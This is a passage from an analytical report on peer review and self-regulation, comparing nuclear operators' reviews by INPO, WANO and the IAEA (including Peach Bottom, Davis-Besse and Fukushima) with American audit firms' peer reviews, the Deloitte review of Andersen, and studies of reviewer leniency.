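INPO has always had a regulator behind it. The NRC can order a plant to close, and a utility that ignores INPO's criticism may have to answer to the NRC. World Nuclear News reported that William Reilly, a co-chair of the oil spill commission, called INPO's self-regulation a great success, but said it was a complement to government oversight and "not a substitute" for it.

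The commission gave two examples of self-regulation failing. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks had badly misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices. Electric utilities avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Neither programme sent experts from one company to inspect another, as INPO does, so these failures are a warning about self-regulation in general more than about peer review.

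Devanney thinks plants would run just as well under INPO if the NRC disappeared. A reader who replied to his essay recalled that staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they felt justified. One anonymous comment proves little, but it fits the claim that INPO had an influence the NRC lacked. Devanney's prediction is untested, because INPO has only operated while the NRC was also overseeing plants.

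Even so, the two bodies have been on friendly terms. When Pate appeared before the NRC in 2002, shortly before he retired, every commissioner praised him warmly, and one recalled that they had all attended INPO's awards events for chief executives. Some of this was farewell courtesy, but a regulator that admires the industry's reviewers may be slow to ask whether they have become too lenient.

INPO also had many similar plants to compare. In 2011 the United States had 104 reactors, built to a few designs at fixed sites. A maintenance engineer from one could understand much of what he saw at another, and a grade of 2 meant roughly the same thing in Ohio as in Georgia. Offshore drilling operations vary more. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that his industry kept moving to new places and introducing new technologies. He thought it could borrow INPO's principles for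 sharing good practice, but seemed to doubt it could copy the whole model. When every site is unusual, a manager who gets a bad grade can more plausibly say that the reviewers didn't understand his operation.

Finally, nuclear operators had little to lose by letting one another in. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they did not risk losing customers by letting in an engineer from another state. Oil companies compete for the same fields and guard their technology. The official then in charge of regulating offshore drilling warned the commission that the companies might not want inspectors to see confidential technical information, and oil executives wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. Some American states have since opened electricity generation to competition, and INPO has survived. The lack of trade secrets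 may therefore have mattered more than the lack of rivals, because a utility gives away very little by letting a competitor watch its crew replace a pump.

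## What nuclear peer reviews reported and missed

Nuclear operators have reviewed one another for more than forty years, and some of the plants they reviewed later had accidents or scandals. Investigators can usually establish afterwards what was wrong with a plant, but outsiders can rarely compare that with what the reviewers saw and wrote. Even the American regulator, the NRC, which may read INPO's reports, does not review them in detail, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014).

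### Diplomacy as a working method

Wahlström and colleagues found that WANO expects its team leaders to polish blunt statements. They also wrote that a reviewer's observations should state facts rather than opinions, use neutral language, and never criticise a person.

Rules like these make reviews fairer, but they make some problems hard to report. Suppose a reviewer sees a maintenance manager shout at a junior engineer who has brought him bad news. The reviewer can record the incident, but if he writes that the manager frightens his staff into silence, he has offered an opinion and criticised a person, even though this may be the most important thing he learned on the visit.

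The researchers showed that WANO expected its leaders to be tactful. They did not compare drafts with final reports, so they could not show that tact had ever made a dangerous fault look minor.

They found the IAEA's published reports diplomatic. By their summary, the IAEA had concluded from its OSART missions that even the best plants had something to improve and even the weaker ones had practices that others could copy. This is probably true, but it is also an example of that diplomacy, because no government could object to it.

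Wahlström and colleagues mention a far more drastic published review from the 1990s, which covered all the nuclear plants of Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility. It led the company to shut several of them for extended periods, and the full text was put online. Reviewers can evidently be blunt in a published report, at least when the owner is prepared to hear bad news.

### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after reports that its operators were sleeping on shift. INPO had been complaining about the plant for more than two years. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out the history in January 1988 in a confidential letter to a board committee of the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC with INPO's earlier correspondence and some of its reviewers'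 field notes. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given good warning, but many of the attached papers date from before the shutdown and support his account.

| INPO evaluation | Grade (5 is worst) | Findings related to or carried over from earlier visits | INPO's message to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Not given in the letter | 26 | Improvement is slow and managers avoid confronting poor work |
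| December 1985 | 5 | 25 | Standards are "unacceptably low" |
| October 1986 | 4 | 23 | Some progress, but supervisors need to oversee operators better |
| September 1987, after the shutdown | 5 | Not given in the letter | Many of the same problems remain |

In December 1985, the reviewers recorded 431 shortcomings, of which 141 concerned how people did their jobs. They noted that some operators outside the control room were reading unauthorised material on duty. INPO put the plant in its lowest category, where it had placed only three others among the 44 plants it had evaluated since its previous visit. A smaller team returned in April 1986 and saw a technical adviser kick the operator of a running reactor behind the knee. The supervisor who saw this horseplay did not reprimand the adviser.

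The company's managers tried to rebut the findings. At the exit meeting in January 1986, they successfully challenged four or five items, and the discussion then focused on those. Pate wrote to the chief executive a few days later that this had happened at several evaluations. He added that even if INPO dropped a fifth of its observations, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more than most plants. The chief executive replied that his managers had raised their objections to help INPO improve its inspections.

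The reviewers at Peach Bottom found serious faults and said so, but the host did not correct them. The failure was mainly at the last of the four points where a review can lose a problem. Defenders of peer review can fairly cite the case as proof that peers can be blunt with a chief executive.

But the papers also show that INPO was more candid with the company's chief executive than in its formal reports. After the December 1984 visit, its representative gave the chief executive a separate paper describing a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor performance. Plant managers believed their superiors would overturn any strong action they took. INPO said it left such "subjective" comments out of its evaluation reports. The company had recently arranged for its insurer to receive those reports, so an insurer that read nothing else would have missed INPO's best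 explanation of why the same faults kept coming back.

INPO also improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4 in November 1986, less than five months before the shutdown, though it told the company at the time that the number of open issues had not fallen significantly. The papers do not show whether the reviewers saw real improvement in some areas, as Pate later wrote, or wanted to encourage managers who were at last trying.

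INPO also did not discover the worst of the misconduct. In late 1986, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, without result, and then reported it to the NRC. INPO later read the company's interviews with staff and contractors, who described rubber-band fights, video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Operators can behave well for a review team that stays two weeks, but doing so is much harder in front of someone who works every shift with them.

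Pate eventually concluded that the company's most senior managers were at fault because they had played down problems for years. Yet INPO had been complaining to these same managers. His chronology records no approach to the board until August 1987, five months after the shutdown, and then only because a board committee asked for a briefing. Chief executives understood a grade of 5 to mean problems bad enough to close a plant, but the NRC did not order the shutdown until nearly 15 months after INPO gave that grade.

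The regulator had also struggled to get through to the company. In June 1986 the NRC proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors and complained of a "generally complacent attitude" among operations staff. In September 1987 its chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). One executive afterwards described the meeting to an industry adviser as just another hurdle. But the NRC, unlike INPO, had the power to keep the plant closed.

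Publicity may have helped too. Austin sent INPO's letter to the NRC on 29 January 1988. He resigned on 3 February, after it had become public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), an advocacy group. Three years of private criticism had not removed anyone at his level. But when he resigned, the plant had been shut for ten months and the board was already looking outside the company for a new head of its nuclear business, so publication may only have hastened his departure.

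### Plants with good reputations

Reviewers face a harder test at an admired plant than at a plainly poor performer like Peach Bottom, and the best-known American case is Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002, its owner found that leaks from cracked tubes had badly corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel, one of the barriers that keep radioactive material inside. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) also recounts that the regulator had let the plant delay the shutdown needed to inspect for cracks.

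The damage had taken years. NRC inspectors concluded that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten the cavity, although the plant had a programme for finding such corrosion. There were plenty of signs. Workers had noticed boron deposits around openings above the vessel in the mid-1990s, and the deposits were rust-coloured by the end of the decade. Staff who once replaced the filters on a radiation monitor every month were replacing them daily. They had rarely needed to clean the air coolers, but cleaned them 18 times in 1999. Robert Saunders, an executive of the owner, gave this account at WANO's 2003 meeting in Berlin, which Nuclear Engineering International covered.

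Over the same years, Davis-Besse was regularly among the ten or fifteen best-performing plants in the United States. In 2001 it produced 99.7 percent of its maximum output. Other operators sent people to learn from it, and Saunders said its managers and employees had become arrogant. Its output was high partly because the plant had put off repairs to keep running.

INPO evaluates American plants about every two years, so several of its teams probably visited while the corrosion was spreading. These accounts don't show what the teams saw or wrote, and finding out would require INPO's reports and field notes from those years. A team might have overlooked the filters, accepted the plant's explanation because of its reputation, or raised the matter and met the same indifference as at Peach Bottom.

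The evidence most strongly suggests a shared blind spot. A task force that studied the near-accident blamed the owner, the nuclear industry and the NRC for failing to follow up on other plants' earlier experience. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the discovery surprised both the industry and the regulator, and that only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987. Government inspectors, who had no plant of their own to protect, missed the problem as well as INPO's reviewers.

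Some operators knew what to look for. Électricité de France had dealt with cracking in its own vessel heads in the early 1990s, and Duke Power, an American utility, had learned from it. A Duke engineer on an INPO team might have asked a question that nobody at Davis-Besse was asking. This is the episode's best argument for using peers as reviewers, but it depends on which peers the reviewing body sends.

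A year after the discovery at Davis-Besse, workers badly damaged nuclear fuel while cleaning it at Paks, a Hungarian plant. Paks, too, had a good reputation, and its managers had been active and conscientious members of WANO. Sig Berg, WANO's managing director, told the Berlin meeting that WANO had studied a number of such events for common causes. The "most deadly", he said, was believing that a plant was performing well when it no longer was.

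At the same meeting, David Gilchrist of British Energy described a harsh review by WANO. The company generated about a fifth of the United Kingdom's electricity, and WANO had examined its head office in July 2001. Gilchrist recalled that the areas needing improvement were "just about everything". When reviewers returned in June 2003, they found progress unacceptably slow. British Energy had asked for the review and was close to insolvency when Gilchrist described it, so neither WANO nor the company had much reason to pretend that all was well.

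Peers were thus bluntest about companies whose troubles were already visible, while the plants that surprised everyone were ones they admired. This would fit the theory that reviewers defer to prestige, but it could also result from which cases become known. A company in open difficulty loses little by disclosing a harsh review, whereas one that fixed its problems after such a review and kept its good name has no reason to mention it.

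### What a host can hide

Reviewers also depend on the host for much of their information. In 2002, top executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) resigned after the company and its regulator confirmed that staff had falsified reports and concealed changes to equipment for more than a decade. According to the National Research Council, TEPCO admitted to 29 cases of false reporting between 1988 and 1998 and to fraud in safety inspections at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1993 and 1994.

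This case is a poor test of whether peers are lenient. WANO was only beginning its reviews when the inspection fraud took place, and by early 2000 only half of the world's plants had hosted one. A team that came later would have been reading false records about work it had not seen. WANO reviewers also watch people work, which offers some protection against falsified records, but they could not have watched inspections that were already over. Unless reviewers had some reason to doubt the records, they would not have found the problem, so they would never have had to decide whether to report it.

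The host can also refuse access. When INPO asked in December 1987 to see Philadelphia Electric's investigation of the sleeping operators, the company refused. Pate telephoned its chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had an "inherent right to know". After a long conversation, the officer agreed to let one INPO manager read the material at company headquarters. The manager found about seven inches of documents describing conduct worse than the company had admitted. If Pate had accepted the refusal, INPO would have been left with the company's milder account and could have repeated it in good faith.

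### Governments reviewing governments

The IAEA also sends teams to review national regulators, and in 2007 one examined Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. Four years later, an earthquake and tsunami led to fuel melting in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament wrote that the country's regulators "did not monitor or supervise nuclear safety" and that TEPCO had used its cosy relationship with them to weaken the rules.

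The 2007 team almost certainly knew that the agency belonged to the same ministry as the office that promoted nuclear power. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Carnegie Endowment, 2012) reports that critics had said long before the accident that this made the agency timid. But it is harder for an outsider to learn how often officials gave way to a utility than to read an organisation chart. The parliamentary commission was also writing after the disaster, when everyone knew which failings had mattered. A difference in tone between the 2007 review and the 2012 inquiry would therefore not prove that the earlier team had softened its findings.

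A foreign expert who had taken part in peer reviews of Japan's regulatory system told the Carnegie Endowment anonymously that nobody had clearly defined the duties of industry and regulator, so each could accuse the other of neglecting its duties. If he already thought this during his visits, at least one reviewer had noticed the problem before the accident. But he was speaking after the accident, and may have seen the problem's importance only then.

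Elsewhere, IAEA reviewers criticised regulators in several countries for focusing on worn parts and neglecting other dangers when they extended the lives of old reactors. Japan's regulator did much the same in February 2011, when it allowed the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi to run for another ten years without reconsidering the threat from tsunamis.

A gentle report may also be the fairer one. An IAEA mission to Fukushima in May and June 2011 praised the plant's operators highly, while an inquiry appointed by the Japanese government criticised them for delays in cooling two of the reactors. The Carnegie Endowment largely took the operators' side. In one control room, the operators had lost all their instruments and needed almost three hours to restore some of them, using cables and batteries scavenged from around the site, including from their own cars. The IAEA mission did criticise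 TEPCO's calculations of how far a tsunami would run up the slope towards the reactors. It might have been harsher if TEPCO had mentioned its own preliminary study from 2008, which suggested that the company had seriously underestimated the danger.

Governments also review one another on paper. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each country reports on its nuclear programme and the others comment. In 2010, GAO asked the participating countries how well this worked, and 32 answered a question about its effect on the reports. Thirty thought peer review was very or somewhat effective in getting countries to describe and acknowledge their problems. Only 20 thought the same about getting enough technical detail to understand a particular safety concern, and ten said it made no difference. Across the question's six parts, the countries gave 192 answers, and only one was that the process was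 ineffective.

The countries were rating a process in which they were both reviewers and reviewed, so the near-absence of complaint proves little. It is more informative that they were happier with how fully governments admitted to problems than with how clearly those problems were described. In its reports of 2004, 2007 and 2010, Japan had assured the other countries that it gave priority to safety.

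### The tsunami and the scope of a review

WANO's managing director told students in August 2011 that WANO had by then reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once (Felgate, 2011, in *Post-Fukushima WANO*). Its reviewers had therefore been to Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO had prepared the plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, but the one that struck was about 13 metres high as it reached the shore. The water disabled the reactors' cooling pumps and almost all the emergency generators.

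WANO mainly examined how people ran their plants and had no established role in judging a plant's design. Felgate's list of likely reforms included making emergency preparedness a core subject of reviews and adding the storage of used fuel. A team could have written an entirely honest report about well-trained crews at Fukushima without mentioning that the generators stood in the path of a flood. In that case, the omission would have come from what WANO and its members had decided reviewers should look at, not from reviewers overlooking the danger or keeping quiet about it.

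That decision may have reflected a shared blind spot. Felgate acknowledged that WANO, and to some extent the industry, had focused more on preventing accidents than on limiting the damage from them. He also showed a list of storms, floods and earthquakes that had struck nuclear plants, under the question "Should We Have Been Better Prepared?" After a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France in 1999, the French regulator made all 19 of the country's nuclear stations reassess their defences, and the improvements cost €110 million. Industry officials admitted to the Carnegie Endowment that Japanese experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine their own plants. Operators may have left flooding out of peer reviews because they did not think of it or because better defences would be expensive, but Felgate's presentation does not show which.

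WANO learned a good deal when it asked its members a different question. Six days after the tsunami, it told them to check whether they could cope with floods, earthquakes and a complete loss of power, and to reply within about two months. Every commercial operator did so, except at TEPCO's two stricken stations. They reported 218 cases in which equipment needed in an earthquake had not been certified to survive one. In another 151, operators had not properly stored or positioned equipment for severe accidents, and in 79, equipment that should have been ready was missing or did not work.

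A visiting engineer could have found many of these faults by looking in a storeroom. Operators reported them within weeks, which suggests that fear of embarrassment had not been the main obstacle. But they were reporting on themselves just after a disaster, when admitting a gap looked responsible, and the same admission might have taken more courage in 2009.

### WANO's figures from 2011

Felgate asked his audience whether WANO had failed, and gave some reasons to think it had fallen short. WANO aimed to review each station every six years, but 21 stations had waited longer, some for 10 to 13 years. It also expected each reactor unit to report at least one event a year that others could learn from, but about 30 units, roughly 7 percent of the world's total, reported none. Some may have had a quiet year, but operators who are reluctant to discuss their mistakes are also more likely to report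 nothing.

He also said that 62 percent of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to experience the industry already had. In these cases someone had found and reported the problem, but another plant had not used the lesson. Austin's papers show how this can happen. In December 1983, INPO warned utilities about a series of mistakes with control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. It then issued a formal report, which the training coordinator at Peach Bottom added to the operators' required reading list, but the plant's operations engineer removed it. In March 1986, operators at Peach Bottom mishandled their control rods. An INPO investigator did not think poor training was a major cause, but Pate was concerned enough to raise the matter in person with the company's top executives.

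The 62 percent does not measure how often reviewers softened their findings. WANO decided which events were important and which were related to earlier ones, and a reviewer may never have discussed the relevant lesson with the plant concerned. The figure suggests that franker reports alone would not have prevented most of these events, since the industry already had the information. Felgate also raised concerns about repeated findings at the same plants. He said the industry's performance had levelled off over the previous five years, and that the weakest quarter of plants had not caught up with the best.

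### Changes since 2011

WANO's reforms dealt with several of these weaknesses. It shortened the interval between reviews to four years, gave each plant a confidential rating, added the storage of used fuel to its reviews, and issued guidance on managing severe accidents. It also began requiring a review of each operator's head office every six years. WANO reported in Nuclear Plant Journal that every member had had at least one by 2018. These reviews give the team a formal reason to examine the senior managers, whom INPO eventually blamed at Peach Bottom, although the results still go to the company.

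The reforms went less far on design. WANO's teams now study some design information beforehand and consider whether a plant properly looks after the features its safety depends on. They do not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it. A reviewer could ask whether staff test the flood doors, but the operator and the regulator still decide whether the sea wall is high enough.

There is little public evidence of what the reforms have achieved. WANO's account indicates that it now keeps to its review schedule, which would mean that stations no longer wait more than a decade. Outsiders would learn more from an update of Felgate's other figures, especially the share of important events with known precedents and the number of findings that recur. Even a fall in findings would be ambiguous. Wahlström and colleagues foresaw in 2003 that reviewers might one day have very little to report, either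 because plants had improved or because their staff had learned what reviewers usually ask.

Outsiders have at least attempted such a check on Japan's own reforms. The Asia Pacific Initiative, a Tokyo think tank, went back after ten years to see how far the country had acted on the recommendations of its accident inquiries, because investigators there usually disband once they have published (*10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*). WANO, by contrast, assesses its own operations internally every four years.

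The fifteen years without a major release of radiation since the Fukushima accident are weak evidence that the reforms worked. The Carnegie Endowment calculated that there had been about one major release for every 7,500 years of reactor operation. With a little over 400 reactors in service, the world has accumulated roughly 6,400 reactor-years since the accident. If the reforms had accomplished nothing and the old rate still held, the expected number of major releases in that time would be about 0.85, and the chance of having none would be about 43 percent.

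## What audit firms' reviews of one another showed

American audit firms were far more open about their reviews than nuclear operators are. Every firm that audited a listed company had to be reviewed by peers every three years, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) kept the reviewers' opinions in a public file. Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) later replaced these reviews and covered many of the same firms, so researchers can compare what peers wrote about a firm with what outsiders later found.

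The comparison is imperfect because a firm could have improved or declined between the two visits, and because the inspectors do not give an overall grade as the peer reviewers did. The public file held the reviewers' opinions but not their notes, so it is better evidence that a review was lenient than of why it was.

### How auditors graded one another

Reviewers judged whether a firm's quality controls worked, mainly by interviewing staff and reading the files from a sample of its audits. They considered a weakness significant if it left more than a remote chance that the firm had broken professional standards. If they found no significant weaknesses, they gave a clean opinion. If they found some that were not serious, they listed them, but the opinion was still "unmodified". Serious weaknesses led to a modified opinion and very serious ones to an adverse opinion. In one adverse opinion,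 the reviewers wrote that five of the six audits they had examined were substandard.

The Public Oversight Board, a separate body of five prominent outsiders funded by the firms' dues, supervised the programme. Its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) says that since 1978 the profession had ordered firms with poor reviews to hire an outside consultant 137 times, often to check their audits before they issued them, and to have their next review early 55 times. In December 2001 the profession voted to expel a small firm that had not made the changes it agreed to after an adverse opinion.

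### Deloitte's review of Andersen

The programme's best-known failure involved Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Andersen had earned about $1m a week from Enron in audit and consultancy fees, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). In November 2001, Deloitte & Touche had almost finished reviewing Andersen. Less than a week before the review's final meeting, Enron announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years.

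Deloitte decided to do more work, and Andersen asked for it too. The reviewers had not selected Andersen's Houston office, which was mainly responsible for auditing Enron, so they now examined a sample of audits from Houston and three other additional offices. They also checked Andersen's guidance and training on the matters Enron was correcting, such as its use of special purpose entities, the separate companies through which it kept debts off its books. They did not examine the Enron audits themselves, because the programme's rules usually excluded audits that were the subject of a lawsuit.

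Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified opinion but made some criticisms, which Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* summarised. Deloitte found that Andersen had not properly documented certain procedures on some audits. It also found fault with the letters in which clients' managers vouch for the information they have given, and with how Andersen communicated with audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's auditor. Andersen said it had dealt with these points or would do so.

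Deloitte reached this verdict after Enron had admitted that its accounts were wrong. The Public Oversight Board, which had a representative at the final meeting, dated the verdict to December 2001. Accountancy Age's *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001) described the review as just completed on 3 December, the day after Enron filed for bankruptcy, although Deloitte still wanted to do more. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002) dated the verdict to 31 August 2001, before the scandal broke, but that was the end of the year for which Deloitte examined 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*.

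That makes the verdict look worse, but it doesn't prove that Deloitte softened its findings. A firm can have reasonable controls and still perform one disastrous audit, and the programme warned readers that an unmodified opinion did not assess any individual audit. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing this review, read Deloitte's working papers and agreed with the opinion. If Deloitte recorded a serious weakness and then dropped it, the staff either missed the omission or accepted it.

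The programme's design is easier to criticise. It excluded audits that were the subject of lawsuits, and because a lawsuit is often the first public sign that an audit has gone wrong, this kept reviewers away from some of the audits most likely to have faults. A separate committee looked into alleged audit failures, but it rarely read the audit files and did not meet the auditors who had done the work. Investors who saw that Andersen had passed its review could easily have assumed that someone had checked the audit they were worried about.

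Deloitte had also conducted Andersen's previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems. A harsh verdict in 2001 would have raised questions about what it had missed three years earlier, but Deloitte also risked its own reputation by passing Andersen at such a moment. Charles Bowsher, who chaired the Public Oversight Board that supervised the review, had been a partner at Andersen until 1981. That was two decades earlier, and his board readily criticised the profession, but even the outsiders who understood auditing had often learned it at the firms they oversaw.

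### The oversight board's verdict

The Public Oversight Board voted in January 2002 to disband. In a paper published with its final report, the board wrote that peer review had lost credibility because it was "perceived as being 'clubby' and not sufficiently rigorous". It credited the early reviews with major improvements at firms large and small, and said that the process still helped to improve audits. But it no longer wanted the biggest firms to review one another, and proposed that an independent body's own employees review them instead.

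The board was not neutral by then, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the largest firms had planned its replacement without consulting it. But its complaints about the profession concerned specific events. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations, some more significant than others, of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The board was preparing to check other large firms for the same problem when, in May, the AICPA section that ran the peer reviews refused to pay for the work. The firms then agreed to a more limited check, but by January 2002 they had still not handed over documents the board had requested in July 2001.

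PricewaterhouseCoopers received an unmodified opinion in its 2000 peer review, with a letter of comments. Its reviewers may have judged that the firm was dealing with the violations. But an investor who saw only the opinion would not have guessed that the firm had just been through such a scandal.

The most direct allegation of softened findings comes from an SEC study that was never published. CNN/Money, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that SEC staff had examined peer reviews of the five largest firms and found what they considered major mistakes, which the final assessments often ignored. That would support critics' suspicions, but the account is second-hand and doesn't include the number of reviews or the reviewers' reasons. An SEC spokeswoman told the Journal that the study "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became the agency's chairman in August 2001. Pitt had worked as a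 lawyer for all five firms, but the Journal had no specific information that he had cancelled the study.

### What clients did after an opinion

If every review had been an exchange of favours, clients would have had no reason to pay attention to the results. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) tested whether clients did pay attention by counting how many listed clients each audit firm gained and lost in the year after its opinion. They used 1,001 opinions from 1997 to 2003, one for each firm. Of these, 914 came from firm-on-firm reviews, 73 from reviews organised by private associations of accounting firms, and 14 from teams that the AICPA appointed. They left out Andersen because its review coincided with the Enron scandal.

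| Opinion | Audit firms | Average change in number of clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses listed | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

The typical firm had only one listed client, so most firms neither gained nor lost any. But 29 percent of firms that received a modified or adverse opinion lost more clients than they gained, compared with about 6 percent of firms that received a clean one. The pattern remained when Hilary and Lennox allowed for firms' size, whether they were being sued, and how many clients they had gained or lost the year before.

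Two further tests make it less likely that clients were already leaving bad firms or that the opinions only repeated what everyone knew. Client numbers in the year before an opinion had no significant relationship with its result, so clients moved only after the opinion came out. Hilary and Lennox also separated weaknesses that clients could have noticed for themselves from those they could not. A missing disclosure in published accounts might belong to the first group and a failure to train staff to the second. Only the weaknesses that clients could not have seen were associated with gaining or losing clients.

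The opinions were also somewhat related to audit quality. Thirty-three firms had clients that the SEC took action against over misleading accounts. Those firms were less likely to have received a clean opinion, and their reviewers tended to list more weaknesses. The accounts were older than the opinions, so some reviewers may already have heard of the trouble. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours," the cynical description of peer review that the Public Oversight Board quoted.

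The AICPA had barred two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had broken the rule. But the ban could not prevent indirect reciprocity, especially among the largest firms, which had few firms of similar size to choose from. In the 2001–2002 round, Deloitte reviewed Andersen and KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young. Each reviewer knew that another big firm would eventually review its own work.

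Ernst & Young was blunt in the same round when it gave a modified opinion to McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm. The problems were in practices that McGladrey had recently taken over, and the deficient audits did not involve listed companies, so McGladrey could tell its listed clients that they had little to worry about. Neither of the two very large firms that had full reviews that year received an equally harsh opinion.

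### Who received kinder opinions

*From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) summarises a study by Wallace (1991) that compared the three types of review team and found no significant difference in their results. Wallace concluded that the programme was producing reasonable opinions. But comparing the types cannot show whether firms that hire a friend to review them do better than firms that hire a stranger, because both count as firm-on-firm reviews.

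Hilary and Lennox later found that AICPA-appointed teams were more likely to give unfavourable opinions, but there were only 14 such teams, so this is weak evidence. They also found that reviewers were harsher when they competed with the firm under review. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were within a certain distance, such as 50 miles. Deloitte was Andersen's competitor by that definition, so competition evidently didn't guarantee a harsh review.

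Firms that reviewed others also received better opinions themselves. This could reflect the indirect reciprocity that critics expect, but the rule on who could review is a simpler explanation. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) notes that a firm could review others only if it had received an unqualified report on its own work. This rule excluded the worst firms, so reviewers would have received better opinions on average even without any favours.

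*Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation* (Anantharaman, 2012) provides the strongest evidence of leniency, by comparing audit firms' peer reviews with their later PCAOB inspections. Firms that chose their own reviewers, or probably had earlier relationships with them, tended to receive more favorable opinions from peer reviewers than from inspectors. Reviewers who knew the relevant industry were less likely to be this lenient, and those from the same area as the firm tended to be harsher than the inspectors.

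These differences matter more than any overall gap between peers and inspectors. The gap depended on who the peer reviewer was and who had picked them. If the inspectors had simply been stricter, every firm would have done worse with them by about the same amount. Shared training does not easily explain the variation, since connected and unconnected reviewers had learned the same auditing standards. Leniency towards acquaintances is a better explanation, although a firm with something to hide may also have looked for a reviewer who was unlikely to notice it.

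Local reviewers may have been harsher because they wanted to damage a rival, or because they knew more about the firm and its clients. Anantharaman's further analysis supports the second explanation, because reviewers from similar industries or areas seemed to know more about the particular firm. Hilary and Lennox also offer some support for it. A firm could object to its review in a public letter, and they read every letter and found none that disagreed with the reviewer. Rivals were therefore probably not inventing faults, though some firms may have kept quiet to avoid a public quarrel.

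Löhlein reports that Lennox and Pittman (2010) found audit firms were more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion. A firm might do this because it thought the reviewers incompetent, or because it wanted an easier review next time. Either way, reviewers could see that they might lose a paying client by giving a harsh opinion. A panel that studied the programme in 2000 wanted reviewers to treat the Public Oversight Board as their main client instead of the firm under review. The AICPA rejected the idea and agreed only to address the reports to its own peer review committee as well as to the firm.

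### Preparing the files

Honest reviewers could also get too favourable a picture of a firm's work. Russell and Armitage (2006), again as Löhlein reports, asked audit firms whether they had used various loopholes in the programme. Almost half said they had worked on the files of selected audits before handing them over. Some of this may have been harmless tidying, but a file is the reviewer's main evidence of what an auditor did. If staff can add a missing explanation after learning which audit will be reviewed, the reviewer can't tell whether anyone thought of it during the audit.

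A fifth of the firms had been able to choose which audit the reviewers would examine, and most of those firms chose one that was unlikely to attract criticism. Firms also said that a review every three years left two years in which they could do substandard work. The firms reported this behaviour themselves, and people seldom exaggerate conduct that reflects badly on them, so the true proportions may be higher.

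Vague rules also contributed to lenient reviews. The panel of 2000 thought the profession's quality standards were so general that reviewers found it hard to say when a firm had broken them. As a result, it believed, firms with weaker practices could still receive unqualified opinions. A reviewer who wanted to be kind could use this vagueness, but even a strict one might be sure that a firm's training was poor and still not find a rule that it had clearly violated.

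In a survey by Ehlen and Welker (1996), more than a third of the firms in the AICPA's main programme, whose results were public, described their reviews as more "cosmetic" than "substantial", as did almost two thirds of those in a separate programme whose results stayed confidential. Publication may not explain the gap, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Firms with listed clients had to belong to the public programme.

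### How an opinion can be informative and still too kind

Hilary and Lennox found that opinions contained useful information, and Anantharaman found that some were too friendly. Both can be right. In an invented example, 40 of 100 audit firms have serious weaknesses, and reviewers give modified opinions to ten of those 40 and to none of the 60 sound firms. A client who sees a modified opinion can be certain that something is wrong and has good reason to leave, so the opinions are informative and a study of client numbers would detect their effect. But the reviewers also passed the other 30 weak firms, so those opinions were too friendly.

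An unmodified opinion is much less informative in this example. Thirty of the 90 firms that received one have serious weaknesses, so a client who relies on it has about a 33 percent chance of hiring a bad auditor. Without any reviews, the chance would have been 40 percent.

Clients' reactions show that firms with bad opinions differed from firms with good ones. They don't show how many firms with serious problems received good opinions, because clients saw no warning about those firms. Only 41 of the 1,001 firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample received a modified or adverse opinion. The true number with serious problems may have been 41 or much higher. Hilary and Lennox warned that reviewers may have failed to detect serious weaknesses at some firms.

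Leniency also does more harm when it is uneven. If every reviewer raised every grade by one step, clients could learn to read "good" as "fair" and would still rank the firms correctly. Clients cannot make that correction if only some firms have friendly reviewers. Hilary and Lennox pointed out that some clients may have mistaken a clean opinion from a non-competing reviewer for a sign of high quality. The file named the reviewing firm, but a client would have had to know about that firm's relationships to discount the opinion properly.

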